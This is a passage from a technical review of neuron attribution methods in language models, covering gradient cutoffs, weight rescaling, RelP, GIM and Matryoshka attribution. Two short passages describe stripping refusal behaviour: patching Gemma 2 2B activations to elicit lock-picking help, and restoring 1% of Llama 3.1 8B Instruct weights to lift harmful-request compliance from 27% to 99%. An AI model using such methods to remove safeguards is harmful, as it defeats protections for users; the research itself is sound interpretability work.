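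Activation size is another possible confounder. If neurons with small gradients tend to have large activations, ablating them changes their activations by a large amount, and linear estimates are usually less accurate for larger changes. To check for this, the researcher can match each dropped neuron with another in the same layer that has a similar activation but a different gradient, then drop the matched neurons instead and compare the results.

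Even when neurons are matched by activation, those with larger gradients have higher scores under gradient times activation. Dropping them would remove many of the most important neurons, so faithfulness would probably fall even if their scores were as accurate as the others'. A further control should therefore match neurons by score. For example, it would compare a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 to one with an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.1. Both score 0.6, so any difference in accuracy must come from their different activations and gradients. Matching activation and score at once would also match the gradient, so the test needs two separate controls.

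Finally, the researcher should ablate all the dropped neurons together. Because of redundancy, each may seem dispensable when removed alone even if the group is essential. *GLASS* (2025), a method for switching off neurons while a model runs, uses a score based on the same first-order approximation. The paper notes that when many neurons are removed at once, the score is only a heuristic for ranking them, not the exact change in the loss. If ablating the dropped group damages the model much more than ablating an equal number of matched neurons, the cutoff has discarded something important.

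### The same model with different gradients

There is a more basic objection to any cutoff on gradient magnitude: one can change a neuron's gradient without changing what the model does. In a gated MLP, the up-projection supplies a separate linear factor of each neuron's activation *h<sub>j</sub>*, and the neuron adds *h<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>* to the residual stream, where *d<sub>j</sub>* is its column of the down-projection. Multiply the up-projection weights by a number *c* and divide *d<sub>j</sub>* by the same number. The activation becomes *c* times as large, but the neuron's contribution is the same as before:

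$$(c\,h_j)\,\frac{d_j}{c} = h_j\,d_j$$

Every later layer receives the same vector as before, so the model's output is unchanged for every input. But one unit of the new activation moves the residual stream 1/*c* times as far, so the gradient becomes *g<sub>j</sub>*/*c*.

Take a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, and let *c* be 10:

| | Activation | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Decision with a cutoff of 0.1 |
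|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Keep |
| Rescaled weights | 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 | Drop |

A rule that discards gradients below 0.1 keeps the neuron in one version and drops it in the other, although the two models behave identically. Zero ablation has the same effect in both because it removes the same vector from the residual stream. So the choice of *c* can't affect how well the score of 0.6 estimates that effect.

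Each neuron can have its own value of *c*, so on any given prompt, one could rescale all the neurons with nonzero gradients to give every gradient a magnitude of 0.1. A cutoff then couldn't separate these neurons. Averaging over prompts doesn't help, because each neuron's *c* is the same on every prompt. Setting cutoffs within each layer doesn't help either, because the rescaling can change the order of neurons in the same layer.

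Attribution patching, integrated gradients and conductance avoid this problem because they multiply a change in activation by a gradient, and the two factors of *c* cancel. Akhauri and colleagues' score for neurons also avoids it because it multiplies the up-projection weights by their gradients, which shrink as the weights grow. Ranking neurons by activation size alone has the same problem as ranking them by gradient, but in reverse.

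The objection holds exactly for gated models such as Llama 3 and, as long as *c* is positive, for older models whose neurons replace negative inputs with zero. It doesn't hold exactly for GPT-2, whose neurons apply a smooth curve without a separate linear factor. Multiplying the input of that curve by 10 doesn't multiply its output by 10, so rescaling the weights would change the model's output.

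### How far training fixes the scale

Nobody rescales neurons like this in practice, and training makes some scales much more likely than others. Many models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Suppose a neuron's up-projection weights and its down-projection column both have length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared lengths, which is 2. Rescaling by a factor of 10 raises the penalty to 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. Among rescaled versions of the same neuron, the penalty is lowest when the two lengths are equal, so weight decay would push this neuron back towards its original scale. The push is weak for small changes, though, since a factor of 1.2 raises the penalty only to about 2.13.

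Gradient descent also limits the drift. For a gated neuron, the dot product of the up-projection weights with their gradient is *h<sub>j</sub>g<sub>j</sub>*, and so is the dot product of the down-projection column with its gradient. With very small training steps, the squared lengths of the two weight vectors therefore change by the same amount, so one can't grow while the other shrinks. This holds only approximately under Adam, which scales each coordinate's update separately.

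Even so, a natural scale for each neuron doesn't make gradients comparable between neurons. Let *v* be the gradient of the metric with respect to the MLP's output. The gradient magnitude of neuron *j* is then

$$|g_j| = \lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,|\cos\theta_j|$$

where θ<sub>*j*</sub> is the angle between *d<sub>j</sub>* and *v*. All the neurons in a layer share the same *v* at a given token position, so their gradients differ for only two reasons: the length of the neuron's output vector, and how well the vector lines up with the direction that matters for the metric. A small gradient may just mean that the neuron has a short output vector, which a larger activation can offset.

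Dividing the gradient by the length of *d<sub>j</sub>* removes the scaling problem and leaves only the alignment, so a threshold test should use this version alongside the ordinary gradient. It also makes small values easier to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP output has 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A neuron with a cosine around that size is no better aligned with the metric than a random vector. But it can still have a real effect if its activation is large, so the cosine doesn't test whether its score is accurate either.

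Researchers could also measure how much the scale matters by running the threshold test on a rescaled copy of the model. They would multiply each neuron's up-projection weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and divide its down-projection column by the same factor. If the conclusions changed, that would show that they depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

### Experiments that come close

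A cutoff on importance scores has produced cleaner-looking explanations in image classifiers. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proposed RectGrad, a method that works backwards through the network and removes values whose importance scores fall below a chosen percentile in each layer. This produces a map of the influential pixels. The maps were incomprehensible without a cutoff and improved greatly as it rose to the 20th percentile. But the paper also reports that the cutoff had to exceed the 80th percentile before the maps picked out important regions instead of reconstructing the input image, so a map can look clean without being a better explanation. The cutoff also did not depend on the gradient alone, because the importance scores were zero wherever the activation was zero.

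The closest experiment on language-model neurons comes from Song and colleagues, who studied switching off neurons to save computation. One of their baselines ranks neurons and attention heads by gradient alone. The table shows BLEU, their measure of word overlap with reference answers. The "absolute product" is the absolute value of gradient times activation.

| Model and share kept active | Gradient | Activation size | Gradient times activation | Absolute product | Everything active |
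|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 90% | 10.8 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, 80% | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| Phi-2, 90% | 8.9 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 24.8 | 33.9 |
| Phi-2, 50% | 5.3 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 2B, 90% | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Gradient alone did worst in all five comparisons, by a wide margin for Llama 3 and Phi-2. Switching off the 10% of neurons and heads with the lowest gradients cut Llama 3's score by more than half. If small gradients marked neurons that don't matter, switching them off should have done little damage.

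This result is limited evidence, partly because Song and colleagues' description of the baseline doesn't make clear whether they ranked neurons by the signed gradient or by its absolute value. If they used the signed gradient, the neurons they switched off first had large negative gradients rather than small ones. The comparison also has no row for randomly chosen neurons, so it doesn't show how much damage removing any 10% of neurons would do. Switching neurons off tests whether the model needs them, not whether the remaining neurons' scores are accurate, which is what a threshold test measures.

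### Gradient and activation compared in Llama 3.1 8B

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared eight scores on a much larger scale. To find small groups of neurons that work together on many different prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the final token of about a million prompts. They then used an algorithm to find groups of 2 to 128 neurons that often appeared together, and repeated the process with each score.

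Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on 852,263 prompts. A group counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers. Ablating the group must substantially change the model's next-token predictions, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of at least 0.7. Ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers must also change the predictions by at least 0.7, but ablating all the neurons except the group must change them by at most 0.2. In the last two tests, a few neurons that score highly on a large share of all prompts always stay active.

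Each percentage below is the share of prompts that at least one of the first 10,000 groups explained. The percentages cover only the best groups found with each score, because Shilov and colleagues added groups in order of how many new prompts each explained.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction (main score) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
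| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

All the scores are unsigned. The shuffled groups are the groups found with the main score, but with their neurons swapped at random within each layer. They show how many prompts a group can explain without the right combination of neurons.

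The 6.31% figure means that groups built from the neurons with the largest gradients explained about 54,000 of the prompts, compared with about 85,000 for the main score and 25,000 for the shuffled groups. It doesn't measure how many gradients were accurate or how many were noise. Gradient size therefore helps identify which neurons matter, but combining it with activation works much better. The result is evidence that the largest gradients are not mostly noise. It is weaker evidence about small gradients, because the experiment tested only the top five neurons in each layer.

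The results also bear on the scaling objection, although none of these runs used a rescaled model. Rescaling each neuron by its own factor would change the ranking by gradient alone, and so could lower the 6.31%, but would leave the main score the same. It would also change the ranking by standardised activation times gradient, because standardising (subtracting the activation's average and dividing by its standard deviation) removes the scale from the activation but not from the gradient. This score nearly matched the main one, which suggests that scales in Llama 3.1 8B do not differ greatly between neurons near the top of the ranking.

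The scores that use activation alone are weak evidence about whether output vectors vary greatly in length. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector makes the score independent of scale, but raised the result only from 2.72% to 2.74%. The change might have been larger if the lengths varied greatly. But both scores did slightly worse than the shuffled groups, and they could be equally poor for many reasons. Measuring the lengths directly would settle the question and requires only the model's weights.

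Shilov and colleagues found gradient alone much better than activation alone, while Song and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their tasks differed. Safe pruning requires keeping every neuron the model depends on, including those that are highly active on almost every prompt. Some of these might have small gradients because later layers saturate, and ranking by gradient would remove them early. When Shilov and colleagues tested whether a group of neurons was sufficient, they kept active the neurons that score highly on many prompts, so a scoring method that missed them would do only slightly worse.

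### Large gradients and small effects in toy models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested gradient size directly against ablation, though for whole attention heads and MLPs rather than neurons. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers, then tested them on lists of 8 to 11. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. Ye ranked these 20 components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was replaced with its average.

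The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. The sorting results ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten models that differed only in their random seed. With 20 components, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so −0.18 is consistent with no relationship. Ye therefore overstates the result by describing the gradient in that model as inversely predictive. The average over all ten models is more informative, and it is clearly much lower for sorting than for reversal.

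Ye measured how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, using the average size of the weight gradients for whole attention heads and whole MLPs. For a single neuron, weight gradients and activation gradients can behave very differently. The gradient of the metric with respect to the weight column *d<sub>j</sub>* is *h<sub>j</sub>v*, so its size is the activation size times a factor that is the same for every neuron in the layer. Ranking one layer's neurons by the size of this gradient, at one position, would be equivalent to ranking them by activation size. Ye's correlations therefore can't be used to estimate how well neuron gradients would do.

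The experiments are more useful as a warning against applying one gradient cutoff to every layer. For sorting, the average gradient size of the attention heads was 0.139 in the first layer, 0.172 in the second, 0.093 in the third and 0.052 in the fourth. A cutoff of 0.1 would keep the typical head in the first two layers and drop the typical head in the last two. But the heads whose importance the gradient most underestimated were concentrated in the last layer, where Ye counted 17 across the ten models. The second layer had 21 heads whose importance the gradient greatly overestimated, and the last layer had none. Gradient size also depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a head's value weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the head's behaviour unchanged, but makes the gradients for the value weights a tenth as large.

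Ye also removed the overestimated components in the sorting models together, which lowered accuracy by 43.8 percentage points. Removing just one lowered it by an average of 3.1 points. Ye concludes that joint removal is 14 times as damaging as the individual results suggest, but this compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component. The natural prediction for removing several components is the sum of their individual drops. Ye's counts total 35 overestimated heads across the ten models, or an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed all of a model's overestimated heads, the individual drops would add up to about 11 points, and the actual drop was about four times that.

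A factor of four is still large, and the results varied widely between models. In one, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by only 14. In another, removing single components made almost no difference, but removing them together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero. The models could evidently compensate for losing one component but not the whole group.

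Joint ablation showed that the large gradients belonged to components the models needed, although a threshold test that used only single ablations would have classified those gradients as noise. When Ye removed only the two most overestimated components from each sorting model, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two most underestimated ones.

### An experiment with Gemma 2 2B

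The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a project of about 20 hours that ranked the 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B. As in attribution patching, each neuron's score was the difference in its activation between two prompts, multiplied by its gradient. In one example, the model repeated a question about picking a lock instead of answering it, but started to answer when the question followed a conversation in which it had already agreed to help. Giving the top 100 neurons their activations from the longer prompt shifted the logit difference between the first words of the two responses by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons.

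Another test used a factual question. The model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. A second prompt replaced Dallas with San Francisco, and copying selected activations from it into the Dallas prompt raised the probability of Sacramento from 0.07% to 15.4%. The scores predicted a shift of 7.70 in the logit difference, but the measured shift was 5.71, so the prediction was about 35% too high. In further runs with the same prompts, reversing the direction of the changes reversed the effect all 12 times.

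A reader objected that the large effects were unsurprising, because you would expect a small set of neurons to have a large effect even if neurons were random, especially after sorting by gradient. The author replied that the ranking didn't use the gradient alone. Many neurons with large gradients had nearly the same activation on both prompts, so copying them changed little, and many with large activation differences had tiny gradients. The author found it more surprising that the selected neurons were easier to interpret. Their activations peaked more sharply within a prompt, at an average height of 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons.

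Sorting guarantees large predicted effects for the selected neurons. Suppose the activation differences and gradients of the 239,616 neurons were unrelated random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 largest positive products would add up to about 680, while the products for 100 random neurons would usually add up to between −20 and 20. Sorting alone should therefore produce a huge ratio between selected and random neurons, so the ratio of 221 in the lock example isn't evidence that the model has an unusual structure.

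But sorting guarantees only that the predictions will be large. If the gradients had been useless as estimates, copying the activations of the selected neurons would not have moved the output in the predicted direction. The random control is therefore some evidence that the scores reflect real effects, at least for the highest-ranked neurons on these prompts.

Neither the control nor the author's reply shows that gradient size separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. The reply gives no measurements for neurons ranked by gradient alone or by activation difference alone. Copying equal numbers of neurons from each of those rankings would test the author's explanation directly. Testing whether the gradient indicates reliability would also require comparing neurons with similar predicted effects but different gradients, to see whose predictions were closer to the measured effects. The experiment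 also covered only a few families of prompts. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the same approach shifted the logit difference by 5 to 7, which wasn't enough to overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

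## Do other backward rules or learned masks give more faithful scores?

If gradient size can't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones, we can try to compute better scores instead. One approach keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules so that the scores depend less on the slope at one exact point. Another trains a mask to identify the neurons the output metric depends on most, by replacing the activations of many different combinations of neurons.

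### Relevance propagation and RelP

The modified rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015. LRP starts with the output and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. Ideally the total stays the same at every layer, which is the conservation property. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined this idea with attribution patching, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently. The score keeps its earlier form, but a coefficient *ρ* from LRP replaces the gradient:

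$$\text{RelP}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\,\rho_j$$

In practice, *ρ* is the gradient of a simplified model. The forward pass runs as usual, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants. For a gated model such as Llama 3, Arora and colleagues make four changes:

1. Before each block, the model divides the residual-stream vector by its typical size. RelP freezes the divisor.
2. RelP freezes the attention weights. A neuron gets credit for information that later attention heads copy, but not for changing which tokens they attend to.
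3. SiLU multiplies its input *z* by σ(*z*), a number between 0 and 1. RelP freezes σ(*z*).
4. RelP halves the gradient wherever it passes through the product of the gate and the up-projection.

Doubling the vector that enters a normalisation also doubles the divisor, so the result doesn't change. The ordinary gradient-times-activation scores of the vector's entries at the last normalisation, just before the logits, therefore add up to zero, whatever the logits are. Freezing the divisor makes them add up to the metric instead.

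If the SiLU gate of a later neuron has an input of −2, its output is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. Replacing the input with zero gives an output of 0, so the true difference (original minus replacement) is −0.24. Multiplying the input by the slope gives 0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP instead freezes σ(−2) at 0.12, and −2 × 0.12 gives exactly −0.24. However, this estimate is exact only when the replacement value is zero. If patching changes the input to −1, the true difference is 0.03, while the ordinary gradient estimates 0.09 and RelP estimates −0.12. The RelP rules therefore suit a baseline of zero better than a comparison between two similar prompts.

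The halving corrects for double counting. Suppose a value *x* = 3 feeds both factors of the product. With σ frozen, let the gate equal 2*x* = 6 and the up-projection 5*x* = 15, so the product is 90. As a function of *x*, the product is 10*x*², with a slope of 20*x* = 60. Multiplying the slope by *x* gives 180, twice the output, and halving that gives 90. Arora and colleagues prove that once σ is frozen, the scores through any gated MLP sum to exactly twice its output. Without the halving, a path's score would double at every gated MLP, so a path through five of them would count 32 times.

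But conservation doesn't make each score correct. Suppose one neuron supplies the gate's 6 and another supplies the up-projection's 15. Removing either neuron reduces the product from 90 to 0, so each has an effect of 90. RelP gives each a score of 45, so the scores sum to the output but each is half the neuron's effect. The ordinary gradient would have estimated both effects correctly.

### Agreement with activation patching

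Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for the names task. They didn't freeze the attention weights in these experiments. They needed the halving only for the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, because the others have no gated product. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the measured effects (AtP is attribution patching).

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
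|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
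| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

RelP did better in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. It raised the average correlation for MLP outputs from 0.48 to 0.93. Large values dominate a correlation, so a few very bad estimates could explain a figure as low as 0.01. In GPT-2 small, for example, the estimates were especially poor for the first MLP, which works almost like an extension of the token embedding. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true effects would score 1.

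The largest model, Qwen2 7B, had the lowest correlations under RelP. Its correlation for MLP outputs was 0.62, which means the estimates account for less than 40% of the variation in the outputs' effects. One model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

These experiments also patched whole MLP outputs, which changes the contributions of thousands of neurons at once. The metric is usually much closer to linear in a single neuron's activation, so for single neurons RelP probably has less room to improve on ordinary gradients.

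### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested RelP directly on neurons. They used four sentence templates, ranging from the simple "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and the main verb. For each template, they selected the highest-scoring neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on the 300 training pairs and measured faithfulness and completeness on the 40 test pairs.

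With IG-activations as the scoring method, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP outputs. RelP reduced the size further, to about 200 neurons for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and needed one backward pass instead of ten. A six-token prompt has about 2.8 million neurons if each neuron is counted separately at each position, so the circuit contains roughly one in 14,000 of them.

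The results were similar when Arora and colleagues gave the scoring methods only the original sentences and used zero as the baseline. They also found the hundredfold difference between activations and outputs in Gemma 2 2B and a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

Under RelP, neuron circuits were about the same size as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers had assumed were necessary for circuits this small. Under IG, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger. An SAE is a separate network that learns to approximate a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, ideally with one meaning per feature. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, whereas an SAE's approximation leaves an error that the circuits in this comparison could include as a component.

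In Pythia-70M, by contrast, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. They followed the set-up of Marks and colleagues, which defines "neuron" more broadly. The broader definition may explain much of the disagreement, though the models also differ greatly in size.

A circuit made of neurons may be harder to understand than one made of the same number of features. In one agreement circuit, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun was neuron 12,056 in layer 19. An automatic description linked its positive activations to the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and its negative activations to references to objects or concepts. The description missed the neuron's clear relevance to agreement, which Arora and colleagues found by reading the examples themselves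 and seeing that the negative activations occurred on plural English subjects.

Counting only the 200 neurons also makes the circuits look more compact than they are. The circuits contain no attention heads, which apparently keep working normally during the tests. When Arora and colleagues also ablated connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The test sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences, so the results don't show whether the same neurons handle agreement in ordinary text.

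The neuron experiments also compared RelP with IG, not with plain attribution patching. RelP produced smaller circuits than IG with fewer backward passes, but the experiments don't show how much of that improvement a single ordinary gradient would have achieved.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues did compare RelP with plain attribution patching on larger components, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It tests how well a method ranks attention heads, MLP blocks or the connections between them. For each ranking, the benchmark builds circuits of many sizes and measures their faithfulness. If *F*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the components or connections, the two measures are

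$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. A ranking with a faithfulness of 1 at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 for the smaller half of the sizes and 2 for the larger half also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 1.

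For connections in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP tied with edge attribution patching, which applies ordinary attribution patching to connections and uses unmodified gradients. Both had an average CMD of 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.74 for a random ranking. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but it didn't beat edge attribution patching here, even though they reported only their best variant of RelP. The modified rules evidently don't help with every kind of component.

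### Different rules for attention

Much of the difference between backward rules concerns attention. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The table gives the average CPR over 12 combinations of model and task on MIB's validation set. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

| Method | Average CPR |
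|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| RelP without frozen attention weights | 0.85 |
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |

On the names task in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25, no better than a random ranking. Letting gradients flow through the attention weights raised the score to 1.41, but in Llama 3.1 8B the same change lowered the names-task score from 1.11 to 0.41. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, instead halves the gradient at each product inside the attention head. Its scores were more consistent across models.

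GIM (gradient interaction modifications) instead changes how gradients pass through the softmax. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, developed it to deal with redundancy inside an attention head. In their example, a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and copies the values 1, 1 and 0 from them, so its output is 1. If we suppress the attention score of either of the first two tokens, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we suppress both.

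Gradients also miss the importance of these scores. Let *a<sub>j</sub>* be the attention score of token *j*, *s<sub>j</sub>* its weight after the softmax, and *g<sub>j</sub>* the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

For the first token, the second token's term is zero because both have the same gradient *g*, and the third token's term is nearly zero because its weight is nearly zero. The total is therefore close to zero, although the first two tokens together determine the output.

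On the backward pass only, GIM divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, which makes the weights more even. If three tokens have scores of 0, 0 and −8, the third token's weight rises from about 0.0002 to 0.009, and the gradient for the first token becomes about 27 times as large. But that gradient is still only about 0.002, while suppressing the first two tokens together would change the output by 1. GIM can therefore improve a ranking without accurately estimating the effect. It also freezes the normalisation divisor and halves the gradient at three products, including the gated product in the MLP.

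GIM is designed to reflect the effect of removing several components together, whereas attribution patching estimates the effect of patching one at a time. Suppose a neuron influences only one of two redundant attention scores. GIM may give the neuron a substantial score even though patching it alone has no effect. That score would be wrong as a prediction of a single intervention's effect, but it might help in deciding which neurons to prune.

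*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed halving with adjustable weights. The method starts with the vector that represents the target token in the model's final matrix and carries it backwards through a linear version of each block. At each neuron, it divides the credit between the gate and the up-projection using two weights that sum to 1; the half rule sets both to 0.5. Three more weights divide the credit within each attention head. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, and no second prompt. Its treatment of the softmax breaks conservation, which Jantsch and colleagues accepted to get more stable gradients.

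They tested it on the prompt's tokens by removing the highest-scoring tokens, or all the others, and measuring the probability of the right answer. On factual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing the highest-scoring tokens left an average probability of 5.8%, compared with 9.9% for IG and 14.2% for random tokens. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens gave 33.9%, compared with 24.5% for IG. These results are good for tokens, but a neuron's score can be wrong even when the token scores are accurate, because a token influences the output through many neurons at once.

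### Matryoshka attribution

Mask learning carries out interventions during training, whereas backward rules estimate their effects. Earlier mask-learning methods usually added a penalty for keeping too many components, and needed a separate run for each circuit size. Matryoshka attribution, published by Arora, Acharya and colleagues in September 2026, trains on all sizes at once. It is named after Russian dolls because each smaller circuit fits inside the larger ones.

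Every neuron has a learned score, which starts at zero. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number *k* of neurons to keep.
2. Add the same offset to every neuron's score and apply a sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a mask weight between 0 and 1. The offset is the one that makes the weights add up to *k*.
3. Run the model with each neuron's activation partly replaced by its value on the other prompt. A weight of 0.7 keeps 70% of the neuron's own activation.
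4. Use the gradient of the metric to adjust the scores, so that the right answer becomes more likely.

Suppose three neurons have learned scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their mask weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 if *k* is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 if *k* is 2. A larger *k* raises every weight but keeps the neurons in the same order, so the final scores give a single ranking for circuits of any size.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that after one step of the simplest form of gradient descent, the expected Matryoshka attribution scores are IG scores with extra weight on the middle of the path and their average subtracted. Later steps differ because the masks have changed, so the gradients measure how much each neuron matters when particular other neurons are missing. The method can therefore respond to redundancy in a way that gradients from the intact model cannot.

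The next table gives the average CPR for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with each neuron scored separately at each token. The arithmetic tasks involve addition, months, weekdays and hours. Differentiable binary masking (DBM) is an earlier method that trains one mask with a penalty on its size.

| Method | Four agreement tasks | Four arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attribution patching | 1.77 | 1.21 |
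| IG | 1.81 | 1.13 |
| AttnLRP | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| DBM | 6.05 | 3.48 |
| Matryoshka, learning turned off | 1.87 | 1.15 |
| Matryoshka | 6.50 | 5.94 |

Among the methods that use only gradients, the choice of backward rule made little difference. Ordinary attribution patching did about as well as IG, and AttnLRP was only slightly better. This is expected when single-neuron effects are nearly linear. Matryoshka scored more than three times as high as any of them, and almost all of its advantage came from learning.

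The training took 5,000 backward passes per task. Attribution patching on 300 pairs of prompts would take only 300, although the gradient methods in this comparison generally were allowed 5,000 as well. Training for ten times as long raised Matryoshka's average over all eight tasks from 6.2 to 7.0, so there was still room for improvement after 5,000 steps. The training produces a ranking for a whole task, so explaining a single answer would require training on that prompt alone or using another method.

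The ranking also depends on the training settings. Adam includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. With the usual value of this constant, Matryoshka was worse than IG at finding small neuron circuits for addition, even after four times as much training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues had to make the constant a million times larger to fix this.

### A mechanism, or a set of neurons that scores well?

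A CPR of about 6 is too high for a faithful copy of the model, which would score about 1. On average, the circuits' margin in favor of the right answer was about six times the full model's. Suppose some neurons raise the metric by a total of 10 and others lower it by 7, leaving the full model with a metric of 3. Keeping only the first group gives a faithfulness of 10/3, or about 3.3. This circuit gets a high CPR even though it leaves out neurons that help determine the model's output. Under CMD, its distance from the model is 2.3, which is worse than an empty circuit's distance of 1.

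Matryoshka's training favors such circuits because it adjusts the scores to make the logit difference as large as possible. CPR measures the same quantity. Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against this problem, because CPR still measures the logit difference.

CPR also depends mainly on large circuits. Half of the total comes from circuits with more than half of all neurons, which is why even a random ranking scores 0.25. The smallest circuit it includes has 0.1% of the neurons, or about 2,750 on a six-token prompt. The 200-neuron circuits for agreement are much smaller, so they barely affect the result.

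Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise both problems and propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit favours the right answer, regardless of the margin, and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka loses its large lead, beating IG for some kinds of components and scoring slightly below it for others. Drawing small values of *k* more often during training lets Matryoshka beat IG on compactness but lowers its CPR. The choice between learned masks and gradients therefore depends partly on which measure one considers more relevant.

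Some evidence suggests that the learned rankings reflect more than the training measure. The ranking of attention heads and MLP blocks for subtraction also works well for addition and calculations with months, and it includes two attention heads that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also used the method to find which weights make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. Returning 1% of the weights to their values in the base model raised compliance on a separate test set from 27% to 99%, while accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Restoring the same number of weights chosen by a gradient-based ranking raised compliance almost as much, to 96%, but was less selective. It lowered the score for following instructions from 74.7% to 47.5%, compared with 71.7% for the learned ranking. However, the experiment changed weights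 rather than activations, and although it shows that changing those weights is enough to remove refusals, it does not show how the model decides to refuse.

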